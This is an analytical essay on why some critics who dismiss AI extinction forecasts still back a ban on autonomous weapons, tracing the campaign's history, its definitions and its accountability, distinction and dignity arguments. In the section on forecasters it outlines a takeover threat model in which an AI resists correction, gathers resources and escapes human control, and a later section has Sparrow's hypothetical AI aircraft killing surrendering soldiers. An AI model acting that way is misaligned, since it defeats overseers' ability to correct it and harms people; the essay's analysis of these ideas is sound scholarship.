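# Why critics who reject AI extinction scenarios accept the danger of autonomous weapons

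## What autonomous weapons are and why their acceptance is a puzzle

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014, states have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms with indiscriminate or excessively injurious effects. Diplomats there call them "lethal autonomous weapons", while the human rights groups that want a ban call them "killer robots". In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining them, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that a review conference two months later failed to open negotiations on legal rules.

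Some of the AI researchers who want autonomous weapons banned dismiss as speculation the warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. But the warnings about autonomous weapons also began as forecasts and also reached the public partly through film. The reason people accept one forecast and reject the other is less obvious than it looks, and it depends a good deal on which weapons count as autonomous.

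### From activation to attack

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons by how they work. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then take readings from the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight or radio signals. The weapon compares those readings with a "target profile", a general description of the kind of thing it should hit, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. If the readings match, the weapon applies force without anyone approving the strike. The person who activated it may not know which object it will hit, or when.

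A weapon does not need AI to meet the ICRC's definition, which covers crude devices as well as complex ones. The definition leaves out weapons that are autonomous only in some other respect, such as a missile that steers itself towards a target a person has already picked. It also leaves out targeting software, which proposes people or places to attack while a human formally decides.

| Weapon | What the person does | What the sensors detect | Target profile | What sets off the attack | Autonomous? |
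|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Lays and arms it | Pressure or proximity | Anything heavy or close enough | The victim's own movement | Yes |
| Ship's automatic defence gun | Switches it on and can usually stop it | Radar echoes | Speed and course of an incoming missile | A match with the profile | Yes, in automatic mode |
| Remotely piloted drone | Watches the video, picks the target, fires | Images for the pilot | None; the pilot judges | The pilot's command | No |
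| Drone that picks its own human target | Launches it towards an area | Camera images and other signals | The appearance of a person or group | A match with the profile | Yes |

Many people are surprised that this table includes landmines. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and notes that armies used them with far fewer limits than other autonomous weapons. The resulting humanitarian harm led states to write separate rules for mines.

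Specialists disagree about how to classify guns that defend ships against missiles. The American Phalanx can scan the horizon for incoming missiles and fire at will, according to Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* (2015), and the ICRC counts guns of this type as autonomous weapons. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* (2020), by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, does not call them "fully autonomous" because they are local and defensive, do not target humans, and operate only when people switch them on in an emergency. Sharkey concedes that the distinction is a fine one. Israel's Harpy, a drone that cruises in search of radar signals and dives on those it classes as hostile, is a borderline case. Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, describes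 missile defences as autonomous but not lethal, since their targets are missiles. Neither Sharkey nor Russell wants to ban these guns, so the disagreement is mostly about terminology.

There is no such dispute about remotely piloted drones, because a pilot thousands of kilometres away still decides whom to kill. A drone without a pilot is not necessarily autonomous either. Sharkey's example is the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities by 18 drones and seven cruise missiles. Each drone apparently flew to coordinates that someone had programmed beforehand, which would make it a guided weapon whose targets people had chosen.

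The dispute centres on drones that pick their own human targets. Russell suggests the Turkish Kargu-2 as a real example. It is a multicopter the size of a dinner plate that carries about three pounds of explosive. A 2021 UN report described Kargus hunting retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, though analysts have disputed whether the drones chose those targets themselves.

The definition covers more weapons than most campaigners want to prohibit. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It would allow others to be used against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. The draft that states were considering at the time did not ban targeting people.

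That draft came from the CCW's group of government experts. An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still fit this description if an operator sets the target's parameters in advance. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair of the talks said in September 2026 that the final wording applies to systems based on what they can do, regardless of what their designers built them for. Under the chair's reading, the people planning an attack have determined the group of targets if they have themselves singled out a particular enemy formation. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, the system still falls within the text.

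How much the states agreed on is open to doubt. Turkey said at the same session that it considered the characterization descriptive and that the wider text created no new legal obligations. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, raises the possibility of consensus without agreement in its subtitle.

The breadth of the definition affects any comparison with extinction warnings. If mines count, autonomous weapons existed before this century, so nobody in this century forecast them. The forecast was about a narrower class of mobile weapons that would recognise and hunt people, or a wide range of other targets, in places where nobody could predict what the weapons would encounter.

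### Two meanings of "killer robots"

Campaigners see killer robots as weapons that armies choose to field. Conn (2015), in *From CNN*, summarised a 2015 article by Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, who warned that killer robots were near, would proliferate, would kill many civilians and would be hard to regulate. All of these warnings concern weapons that someone acquires and uses.

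The other meaning comes from the *Terminator* films, in which a military network named Skynet becomes conscious and sets out to destroy humanity. Russell complains in *Issues in Science and Technology* that the media kept illustrating the weapons issue with Terminators, which led the public to think that the weapons were science fiction and that the problem was a machine that hates people. He instead compares a weapon that selects its targets to a chess program, which, once started, makes moves that its author neither chose nor foresaw. Neither has malice or awareness. The ICRC has also had to insist that autonomous weapons are not science fiction.

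A much-repeated remark by Andrew Ng shows how easily the two meanings are confused. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, was asked in an interview about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's fears that AI might wipe out the human race. He replied that he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. The problem might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he saw no productive way to work on it yet. Robohub reposted the interview on 27 February 2015 as *The case against killer robots*, and the text survives on Splinter under the same title. The phrase "killer robots" appears in the headline but not in the sentences quoted from Ng.

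Ng did use the phrase later, in a September interview with Fortune (2015), where he dismissed both "evil killer robots" and superintelligence as hype. The best-known version dates from March 2016, when *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quoted him as saying, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Out of context, that sentence could be read as a view on arms control, and some readers took it that way. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) presented Ng as less concerned than the 116 technology figures whose open letter asked the UN to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The 2015 interviews suggest that Ng was talking about machines that turn on people, and they give no sign of what he thought about weapons.

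### The forecasters and their critics

An extinction scenario is a forecast in which advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. In its usual form, developers build a system that plans and does research better than people, but its training leaves it with aims nobody intended. The system resists correction and gathers resources, because both help with almost any aim, and by the time people understand what is happening, they can no longer stop it. The argument doesn't require the AI to be conscious or to hate people, so Russell can dismiss Skynet and still be one of the best-known people warning that AI may escape human control.

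The forecasters and the weapons campaigners overlap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter in January 2015 on AI safety, including the possibility that machines might wipe out humankind, and another that July calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. When the November 2026 conference failed, Løvold quoted protests from both the institute and Stop Killer Robots, the human rights campaign. But people who worry about extinction do not always worry about autonomous weapons. The institute wrote *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* for effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about extinction. It tried to persuade them that the weapons issue mattered because it had the strong impression that some of them doubted it mattered much.

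AI ethics critics are researchers and campaigners who study discrimination, surveillance, labour and corporate power in AI, and who doubt or reject the extinction warnings. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, are among the best known. These critics often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI systems already harm. Ng's objection was instead an engineer's judgement about how far off such machines were.

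Some AI researchers dismissed extinction scenarios but opposed autonomous weapons before the AI ethics critics' public quarrel with the forecasters. In 2015 Popular Science reported this combination of views in Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Both had told the magazine that fear of an AI apocalypse was largely irrelevant and bad for the field, and both then signed the letter against autonomous weapons. Bengio has since become prominent for warning about extinction. Neither man is an AI ethics critic in the sense above, so their case shows only that the combination is not unique to those critics.

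### Harm that somebody chooses and harm that nobody wants

The two warnings seem to differ in who does the harm. An identifiable person, army or company chooses to use an autonomous weapon and can be held responsible. The UN experts' draft also says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Russell imagines a swarm of small drones programmed to kill every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60. Those drones would be doing what somebody wanted. Loss of control means harm from an AI system that acts against the intentions of everyone who built or deployed it, and the extinction scenario is its extreme case.

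The two overlap. Sharkey, who rejects the extinction warnings, asks readers of Scientific American to imagine the Russian border in 2040. A sensor fault leads an autonomous tank to shoot down an airliner. The other tanks advance, NATO's autonomous weapons respond, and jamming cuts the commanders off from their own machines. Twenty-two minutes later, tanks are closing on six capitals, and no leader can work out how the war began. Armies deployed all of these weapons, but nobody wanted what the weapons did. The Future of Life Institute's appeal to effective altruists also lists loss of control as something autonomous weapons and advanced general AI have in common. Sharkey's scenario does not, however, include a system with its own aims that works to stay out of human control.

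### The puzzle

Forecasters described the dangers of autonomous weapons and of AI-caused extinction before either had materialised. In a July 2015 letter, the Future of Life Institute predicted that autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Fiction spread both warnings. The *Terminator* films popularised the image of rogue machines, and the 2017 short film *Slaughterbots* did the same for swarms of tiny assassin drones. Yet many AI ethics critics dismiss extinction as speculation while taking the danger of autonomous weapons seriously enough to want a pre-emptive ban.

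A critic can consistently accept the danger of autonomous weapons and doubt that AI will cause extinction. The position is harder to defend if the critic's reason for dismissing extinction would have applied equally to the weapons. Critics who say that no AI has ever tried to destroy humanity, or that the idea comes from films, have to explain why similar remarks about killer robots were no reason to ignore the campaign against them in 2013. This problem doesn't arise for critics who find a particular step in the extinction argument implausible.

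There are three possible explanations for why these critics accept the danger of autonomous weapons. The first is that people and institutions the critics already distrust would choose to use the weapons and could be held responsible. The second is that anyone could describe how a drone, a camera, recognition software and an explosive would combine to kill a person, whereas the extinction scenario relies on abilities that no system had shown. The third is that the weapons had military precedents, since armies had already fielded precursors such as the ship's gun and states had already banned other kinds of arms.

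The claim that many AI ethics critics reject extinction scenarios but accept the danger of autonomous weapons needs evidence about each person. Some who reject the extinction warnings have said nothing in public about autonomous weapons, and they cannot be counted as supporters of a ban. Signing a letter about autonomous weapons does not show what the signer thinks about extinction. The evidence has to come from people who have spoken on both subjects, and whether their combination of views needs explaining depends on the reasons they gave.

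## 2007 to 2012: from dismissed science fiction to a human rights campaign

For several years after 2007, the main humanitarian disarmament groups declined to campaign against autonomous weapons, largely because the subject sounded like science fiction. By October 2012, some of them had agreed to seek a ban. The groups had to decide whether to act on a forecast about machines that most people knew from films, so what changed their minds is relevant to the three explanations above. However, they were not AI ethics critics, most of whom took up the issue later, and they were not considering human extinction.

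### Sharkey's early warnings

Noel Sharkey, the Sheffield roboticist who later imagined the accidental war of 2040, learned of military plans for autonomous weapons in early 2007 and spent six months reading US Air Force documents, according to Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009). He published a warning in the Guardian that August. The University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* credits him with more than 340 media appearances and articles in over 50 countries by 2013. The university compiled that count for Britain's national research assessment, so it had good reason to make him look influential. But even people who mocked Sharkey treated him as the public face of the issue.

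Sharkey worried that the machines would be incompetent. An early article in Scientific American explained that computers still could not pick a cow out of a barnyard scene, and Sharkey doubted that robots could tell friend from foe in the confusion of battle. He proposed a global ban until such weapons could comply with the laws of war, which left open the possibility that they one day might. He told Times Higher Education that the danger came from "dumb" machines and that he was not thinking of a Terminator-style takeover. Someone who thought AI was overrated therefore had more reason to share his concern.

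In *The grim reality of robots at war*, Sharkey (2008) also called for international discussion and legislation on "how, where and when" armies could use autonomous robots, before it was too late. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. In their founding *Mission Statement*, Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2009) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons, limits on the range and armament of remotely piloted systems, a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons, and a ban on robot weapons in space. At a workshop in Berlin a year later, most participants voted for a more detailed statement, and 21 people signed it.

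The reception was sometimes contemptuous. The British technology news site The Register covered the Berlin meeting in *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* (2010), which claimed that nobody serious had paid Sharkey any attention. The article mocked one of his examples, in which a robot shoots a little girl who points her ice cream at it because she wants to share. The example reasonably illustrates why a machine might misread a civilian, though it is easy to mock. The Register also wrote of "runaway killer robots", although the Berlin statement was about robots that armies choose to deploy. The same confusion later surrounded Andrew Ng's remark about Mars.

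Sharkey was partly responsible for this reaction. He judged contests on the television programme *Robot Wars*, and by 2009 he had published articles titled "March of the killer robots" and "Robot wars are a reality". The publicity made him well known, but it also made the subject look unserious to the organisations whose help he needed.

### Why the humanitarian groups said no

The fullest account of the refusal comes from Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Scholars of international relations had often argued that popular culture influences global policy, but few had tested this by watching people make policy. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading advocates on both sides of the debate, spent two years as a participant observer at campaign events, and analysed the campaign's material.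 She was interested in how stories shape what people will treat as a real political problem, a looser influence than a film causing a particular decision.

Carpenter found that fiction first hindered the campaign and later helped it. In the early years, causes that sounded futuristic carried a stigma among humanitarian organisations. An officer at Human Rights Watch, which later led the campaign, saw no "taste" for science fiction. Carpenter had earlier reported in *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article for the political science site Good Authority, that ICRAC asked humanitarian disarmament campaigners for help but they refused because of the hype. They feared people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears.

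Richard Moyes, who had worked on the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, was an exception. He approached ICRAC early on and raised its concerns with other groups, as Altmann, Asaro and colleagues recalled in *Armed military robots* (2013). Sharkey failed for about five years to win over the main organisations, but ICRAC existed for only the second half of that time.

According to Carpenter, these groups refused to take up autonomous weapons because they worried about their reputations. Someone with that worry need not have thought the weapons were impossible or harmless, and could privately believe Sharkey while still advising an employer to stay away. AI ethics critics who reject extinction scenarios usually dispute the forecast itself, so the two kinds of rejection are only partly comparable.

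Still, the episode is evidence against a simple version of the three explanations. In 2007 it was already obvious that armies would be the ones to deploy such weapons. The Phalanx gun had been on ships since 1980, and states had already banned anti-personnel landmines, yet the groups said no. A human deployer and a military precedent were therefore not enough to persuade them, though both may have helped once something else had changed. The role of a concrete mechanism is harder to judge. Anyone could describe how an armed robot would find and shoot a person, but software could not yet find a cow, so it was still some way from being able to do this.

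Carpenter's study covers only one campaign and does not compare it with a similar cause that lacked a famous film. Much of its evidence is participants' accounts of their own motives. Campaigners who had since changed their minds might prefer to remember a fear of ridicule than to admit that they were busy or had not understood the issue. Carpenter's sympathies are also fairly clear, since *The SkyNet factor* defends the campaign against the charge of scaremongering. But she did not have to rely entirely on hindsight. In 2012, when Human Rights Watch published its case for a ban, she wrote that she had followed autonomous weapons since 2007 as one of several cases for a book, which means she was watching while the groups were still saying no.

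### What changed their minds

Carpenter's evidence suggests that the issue became respectable because remotely piloted drones had killed people, there was documented research on more autonomous weapons, and armies had already fielded precursor weapons.

The drone deaths are the hardest of these to interpret, because pilots chose the targets of the Predators and Reapers, so the deaths were no evidence that machines would choose badly. Sharkey nevertheless connected them to autonomous weapons in a newsletter article on automating warfare. He wrote that an "illusion of accuracy" had led the battlefield to expand into places where many civilians were dying, and that the CIA was carrying out illegal targeted killings that allowed no chance of surrender or trial. He also complained that many countries were adopting the technology without any international discussion of the rules. On this argument,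 drones were a warning about how governments behave when they acquire a new way to kill at a distance.

For human rights groups, which are used to working on behalf of people who have already been harmed, drones probably also connected a hypothetical weapon to actual victims. The official whose job most clearly linked drones to autonomous weapons was Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions until 2010. He warned that robotic weapons raised serious concerns that human rights and humanitarian organisations had left "almost entirely unexamined". He later credited Sharkey's work with influencing his 2010 report for the UN.

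Present victims of a related weapon seem to have helped get autonomous weapons onto the agenda. Carpenter's evidence does not show that they were necessary, or how much they mattered compared with the research and the precursors.

All three themes appear in *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch (2012) published with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic on 19 November 2012. Its opening chapter uses drones mainly to show where technology was heading, and quotes the robotics writer Peter Singer's comparison of the Predator to the Model T Ford. The chapter emphasizes the growing distance between soldiers and their targets more than the number of people killed.

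Human Rights Watch's account of research relied heavily on what the armed forces had written about their own plans. The Pentagon was spending about $6 billion a year on unmanned systems. In its planning document for 2011 to 2036, it foresaw "gradually reducing the degree of human control and decision making", and in a separate document on ground vehicles it gave full autonomy as the ultimate goal. In 2011 Britain's defence ministry estimated that fully autonomous swarms could be available in 2025. Human Rights Watch compared these plans with official assurances that people would keep control of lethal decisions "for the foreseeable future", and pointed out that this wording did not rule out a change of policy.

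Campaigners could answer the charge of science fiction by quoting the military's own planning documents, which are good evidence of intent. The documents are weak evidence of when the weapons would arrive, because planners have budgets to defend, and the US Navy itself called one of its ideas about autonomous submarines "admittedly futuristic".

Human Rights Watch's precursors ranged from guns that had been in service for decades to unarmed prototypes:

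| Precursor | Status in 2012 | What it did by itself | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | On US ships since 1980 | Searched for, tracked and fired at missiles | At most, accepted or overrode its plan within seconds |
| C-RAM, a land version of Phalanx | At US bases in Iraq from 2005 | Detected rockets and shells and aimed at them | Confirmed the target, with about half a second to object |
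| SGR-1 sentry gun | On test at the Korean border from 2010 | Detected people up to two miles away | Decided whether to fire |
| Harpy | An Israeli system that other countries could buy | Flew to an area, looked for hostile radar and attacked it | Launched it |
| X-47B | Unarmed US Navy prototype | Flew a programmed mission | Started and monitored the flight with mouse clicks |
| Taranis | Unarmed British prototype | Flew with some autonomy | Kept control of any attack, according to the defence ministry |

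The sentry gun was probably the campaign's most useful example, because it aimed at people. Soldiers decided whether to fire, but an engineering journal had reported that the gun also had an automatic mode, so removing the soldier from the decision required only a change of setting.

Human Rights Watch maintained that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist", so the ban it wanted would be pre-emptive. It therefore had to classify guns like the Phalanx as merely "automatic", following Sharkey's distinction between a machine that repeats a set routine in a controlled setting and one that adjusts to an open environment. The Harpy is harder to classify this way, because it attacked radars by itself, yet Human Rights Watch listed it among weapons whose use of lethal force people still controlled. A sceptic could reasonably object that the campaign wanted a ban that would disarm nobody, but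 also wanted enough existing examples that nobody could call the weapons fantasy. I think the better reply is that the sentry guns and prototypes showed a trend, which people can see without agreeing on exactly where autonomy begins.

The forecast also assumed only modest AI capabilities. Some military and robotics experts expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, had argued that robots with "strong AI", meaning a general human capacity for abstract thought, might make wars less destructive. Human Rights Watch answered that many experts doubted whether anyone could build such a machine, and that even a robot with human-like thought would lack compassion and the ability to understand people. A reader who considered human-level AI a fantasy could therefore accept nearly the whole case for a ban while rejecting the extinction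 scenario, which depends on developers building such AI.

### Legal language and "killer robots"

Eight months before *Losing Humanity*, Article 36, a small British organisation that shares its name with the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, had called for a ban in much drier terms. In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, which the ICRC dates to 5 March 2012, Bolton, Nash and Moyes began with the treaties against biological weapons, chemical weapons and landmines. They argued that landmines and autonomous robots work in the same basic way, responding with force to a signal such as the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor. A weapon set off by its victim can rarely distinguish soldiers from civilians. They wanted to prohibit fully autonomous targeting in everything from anti-vehicle mines to the most complex systems under development, though they allowed that missile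 defences might need separate treatment.

They conceded in one sentence that some people might dismiss the subject as science fiction, but replied that armies had already deployed systems that needed less and less human direction. Carpenter reads the sentence as self-defence and as a sign of the worry that had kept other groups away.

Article 36's *Killer robots debate gets serious* describes the organisation as the first NGO to call for an international ban. This is true only if ICRAC, which proposed a prohibition in 2009, counts as a group of scholars rather than an NGO. Larger organisations were also becoming involved by then. Human Rights Watch had asked ICRAC in February 2012 how its concerns related to the laws of war. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* reports that representatives of seven NGOs met in New York on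 19 October and established the campaign. Many of the representatives had worked together against landmines and cluster munitions.

Human Rights Watch then subtitled its report "The Case Against Killer Robots", a striking choice for an organisation where an officer had seen no taste for science fiction. In the text, however, Human Rights Watch mostly writes "fully autonomous weapons", and judges them by the same rule on distinguishing soldiers from civilians that Article 36 had relied on. Its press release referred to "future weapons, sometimes called 'killer robots'", as if the name were somebody else's (Human Rights Watch, 2012). Sharkey had already used the name for years, and Carpenter found that journalists had illustrated stories about autonomous weapons with *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* since 2007.

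Journalists used the science-fiction imagery but, for the most part, reported the argument too. Smith's (2012) report for the news agency AFP, *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges*, opened with "Hollywood-style robots" able to shoot people without permission, but added in the same sentence that campaigners considered them a real possibility and wanted them banned before governments deployed them. Article 36 had expected at least some commentators to dismiss the concern as scaremongering by mad scientists, and was struck that the coverage concentrated on Human Rights Watch's case.

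Carpenter's account of the following years is less positive. She wrote that once the campaign had launched, the old fear of ridicule proved well founded. When states discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, the Wall Street Journal announced "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" and Reuters used a picture from *The Terminator*. In the meeting itself, no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator*. It was defenders of the weapons who brought up science fiction, to portray the campaign as hype. These accounts do not really conflict, because Article 36 was describing the first reactions to one report, and a newspaper can print a silly picture above a serious article.

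Campaigners chose to call the weapons "killer robots", a name opponents would have used against them anyway. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament, told Carpenter that science fiction was "the elephant in the room", and that it worked well to mention it and then move on to the real world. The campaign also adopted a friendly robot called David Wreckham as its mascot. With diplomats, campaigners kept to legal terms. Brehm (2013) briefed the UN Secretary-General's disarmament advisers for the campaign that June and spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", with "killer robots" in brackets in the written statement. Article 36 came to accept the name too. *Killer Robots* (Boillot, 2013), its paper on British policy, appeared four days before the campaign's formal launch on 23 April.

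Carpenter says fiction later helped the campaign, but the evidence for this is thinner than the evidence for the earlier harm. The name "killer robots" plainly attracted headlines. But Human Rights Watch was one of the most influential organisations in its field, and people would probably have noticed its report under a duller title. Three days after the report came out in November 2012, the Pentagon gave journalists a second reason to write about the subject by issuing a directive on autonomy in weapons, which did not rule out developing autonomous weapons. Nobody can know how much attention the name itself added. Carpenter's survey of Americans also suggests that *The Terminator* had little to do with the public's dislike of such weapons.

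Sharkey believes that press attention to the campaign changed how developers talk. He told a House of Lords inquiry that almost everyone building these systems, except Russia, had since promised that a human would remain in control (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He also told the committee that ten years of campaigning at the UN had been "very depressing".

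## 2013 to 2016: the arguments from accountability, precedent and feasibility

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched in April 2013, had to persuade governments, and they were at least willing to listen. Eighty-seven states attended the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Ninety-four attended the third in April 2016, which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) considered unusually high for an informal meeting of experts. The ethicist Wendell Wallach, who supports a ban, wrote in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM, that 19 states had called for a pre-emptive ban by the end of that year.

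Supporters of a ban made several separate arguments. Some are strongest if the weapons are unintelligent, while one of the most influential depends on machines being much more intelligent than any that existed at the time.

### The accountability gap

When an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible. Campaigners call this the accountability gap. Sparrow (2007) worked out the argument in *Killer Robots*, two years before he helped found ICRAC. He started from the principle that somebody must be answerable for deaths in a just war. He wrote that an army that ignores this principle treats its enemies like vermin, and that bereaved families deserve to know who was responsible and why.

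Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It knows that they are surrendering and has reasons for killing them, such as the burden of guarding prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should be tried when an AI does it.

The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, the buyers accepted the risk. And a machine that learns from experience will make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

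Sparrow accepted that a commanding officer could be held responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as officers who order an artillery barrage answer for shells that land in the wrong place. He thought this reasoning failed for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does but do not determine it. In his view, the more autonomy the machine has, the less fair it is to punish the officer.

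The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that punishment must make the wrongdoer suffer in a way that other people could recognise and even pity. No existing or planned weapon came close to being able to suffer like this. If engineers ever built one that could, it would be a moral person, and its death in battle should trouble us as much as a soldier's.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to be held responsible for what they do. He concluded that using the weapons would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who took the blame.

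Sparrow's argument applies to fewer weapons than its fame suggests. He said that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. The responsibility gap he described arises only when a machine acts on something like its own reasons. For that possibility he relied on writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, who expected machines to surpass human abilities, though he doubted that such machines would ever be morally responsible. He therefore based one of the main philosophical arguments against killer robots partly on forecasts from people whose predictions many AI ethics critics would reject.

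Campaigners mostly used a version of the accountability argument that assumes less advanced technology. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) described the worry that a weapon might be so unpredictable that blaming its operator would be unfair, and that no individual would have the guilty mind that criminal law requires. Human Rights Watch brought a report on this accountability gap to Geneva in April 2015, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) had announced.

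According to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology, defenders of the weapons reply that there is no new gap between criminal intent and criminal negligence. An officer who launches a weapon to kill civilians intends the crime, while one who launches it without checking whether it can recognise a surrender is negligent.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, developed this reply by using Sparrow's comparison against him. They considered the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. Nobody seriously doubts that its leader, Joseph Kony, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argued that handing a task to someone who is nearly competent to do it is negligent, just like giving a learner driver the keys and staying at home.

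Simpson and Müller did find a smaller responsibility gap, which exists for all engineered systems. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a bridge built to a proper standard, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. They thought regulators should set a similar "tolerance level" for armed robots, and that what matters is whether the robots distribute risk fairly. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, by Schulzke, proposed instead to look for responsibility throughout the military chain of command.

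The appeal to negligence is convincing when somebody could have foreseen the killing, which is probably true of most real cases. It is less convincing when a weapon that passed its tests, used by an officer who followed the instructions, still kills people who are surrendering. Simpson and Müller can accept some blameless deaths of this kind. But drivers benefit from a bridge that might collapse under them, whereas civilians in a war zone usually don't benefit from the enemy's robots.

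### Distinction, and whether machines might do better than soldiers

The laws of war require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants. Amanda Sharkey's *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018) summarised Noel Sharkey's reasons for thinking that machines could not do this. Their sensors can detect a person but cannot reliably tell whether they are a fighter, a civilian or a wounded soldier. Nobody has written a definition of "civilian" that a computer could apply. Machines also lack the understanding of social situations that lets a soldier recognise children forced to carry rifles or insurgents burying their dead.

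Asaro used the Red Cross's guidance to show how much judgement is needed in deciding whom to attack. Civilians lose protection when they take a direct part in hostilities, which means their act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be intended to help one side against the other. A machine would have to work out what people intended and what their actions would lead to, often from a brief glimpse.

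The roboticist Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech gave the most serious answer. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he began with the atrocities that soldiers commit out of revenge, fear, frustration or sometimes pleasure. He argued that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it has confirmed its target. It can also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and it does not panic. Arkin also thought that robots serving alongside soldiers might deter crimes by recording them.

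Arkin's example of human error was the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Investigators have blamed "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. A robot need not have this weakness. Arkin argued that if robots could obey the law better than soldiers do, armies might have a moral duty to use them.

Arkin's work, partly funded by the US Army, had produced only a prototype tested in simulation, and he expected better-than-human performance "not soon and not easily". In a later debate he suggested limiting the weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter, and to high-intensity wars between states. He supported a moratorium until the technology could meet international standards, but not a permanent ban decided before anyone knew whether it could.

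This reply answers critics who oppose autonomous weapons only because they make mistakes, since that objection disappears if the machines improve. Critics who doubt that armies would use the better machines carefully could still object. Russell has come to think that both sides paid too much attention to accuracy. Even a weapon that rarely makes mistakes could kill more civilians overall if more groups used it, more often and in less clear-cut settings.

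Asaro gave an example of this in Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020). When the US military moved from unguided to precision bombs, he said, the cost of hitting a target fell about tenfold and the lists of targets grew tenfold. Whether civilians were safer depended on both changes. He also suggested a way to use Arkin's technology while a soldier still decides when to fire. If software becomes good at recognising civilians, engineers could build it into a gun as a safety catch that stops the soldier from shooting them.

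### Dignity and human control

Asaro separated the empirical question of whether a computer could make life-and-death decisions acceptably from the moral question of whether it should. His main objection was that people have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill, however well machines perform, because killing lawfully requires someone to consider whether the particular death is justified. He compared this to a trial, where a program that matched judges' verdicts would still not give defendants due process, because they have a right to put their case to someone who can understand it.

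Later writers have usually expressed the objection in terms of dignity. They argue that a machine that kills people because they match a pattern treats them as objects to destroy and does not understand what a life is worth. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, compared such killing to the mechanised slaughter of cattle.

But much of ordinary warfare fails the same test. An artillery shell cannot respect the people it kills either, and the gunner may never see them. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, called the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory. Amanda Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, agreed that they are not unique in offending against dignity and advised campaigners not to rely on that argument alone. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, quoted in Reason's *Let Slip the Robots of War*, went further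 and argued that what matters morally is whether a weapon consistently behaves as it should.

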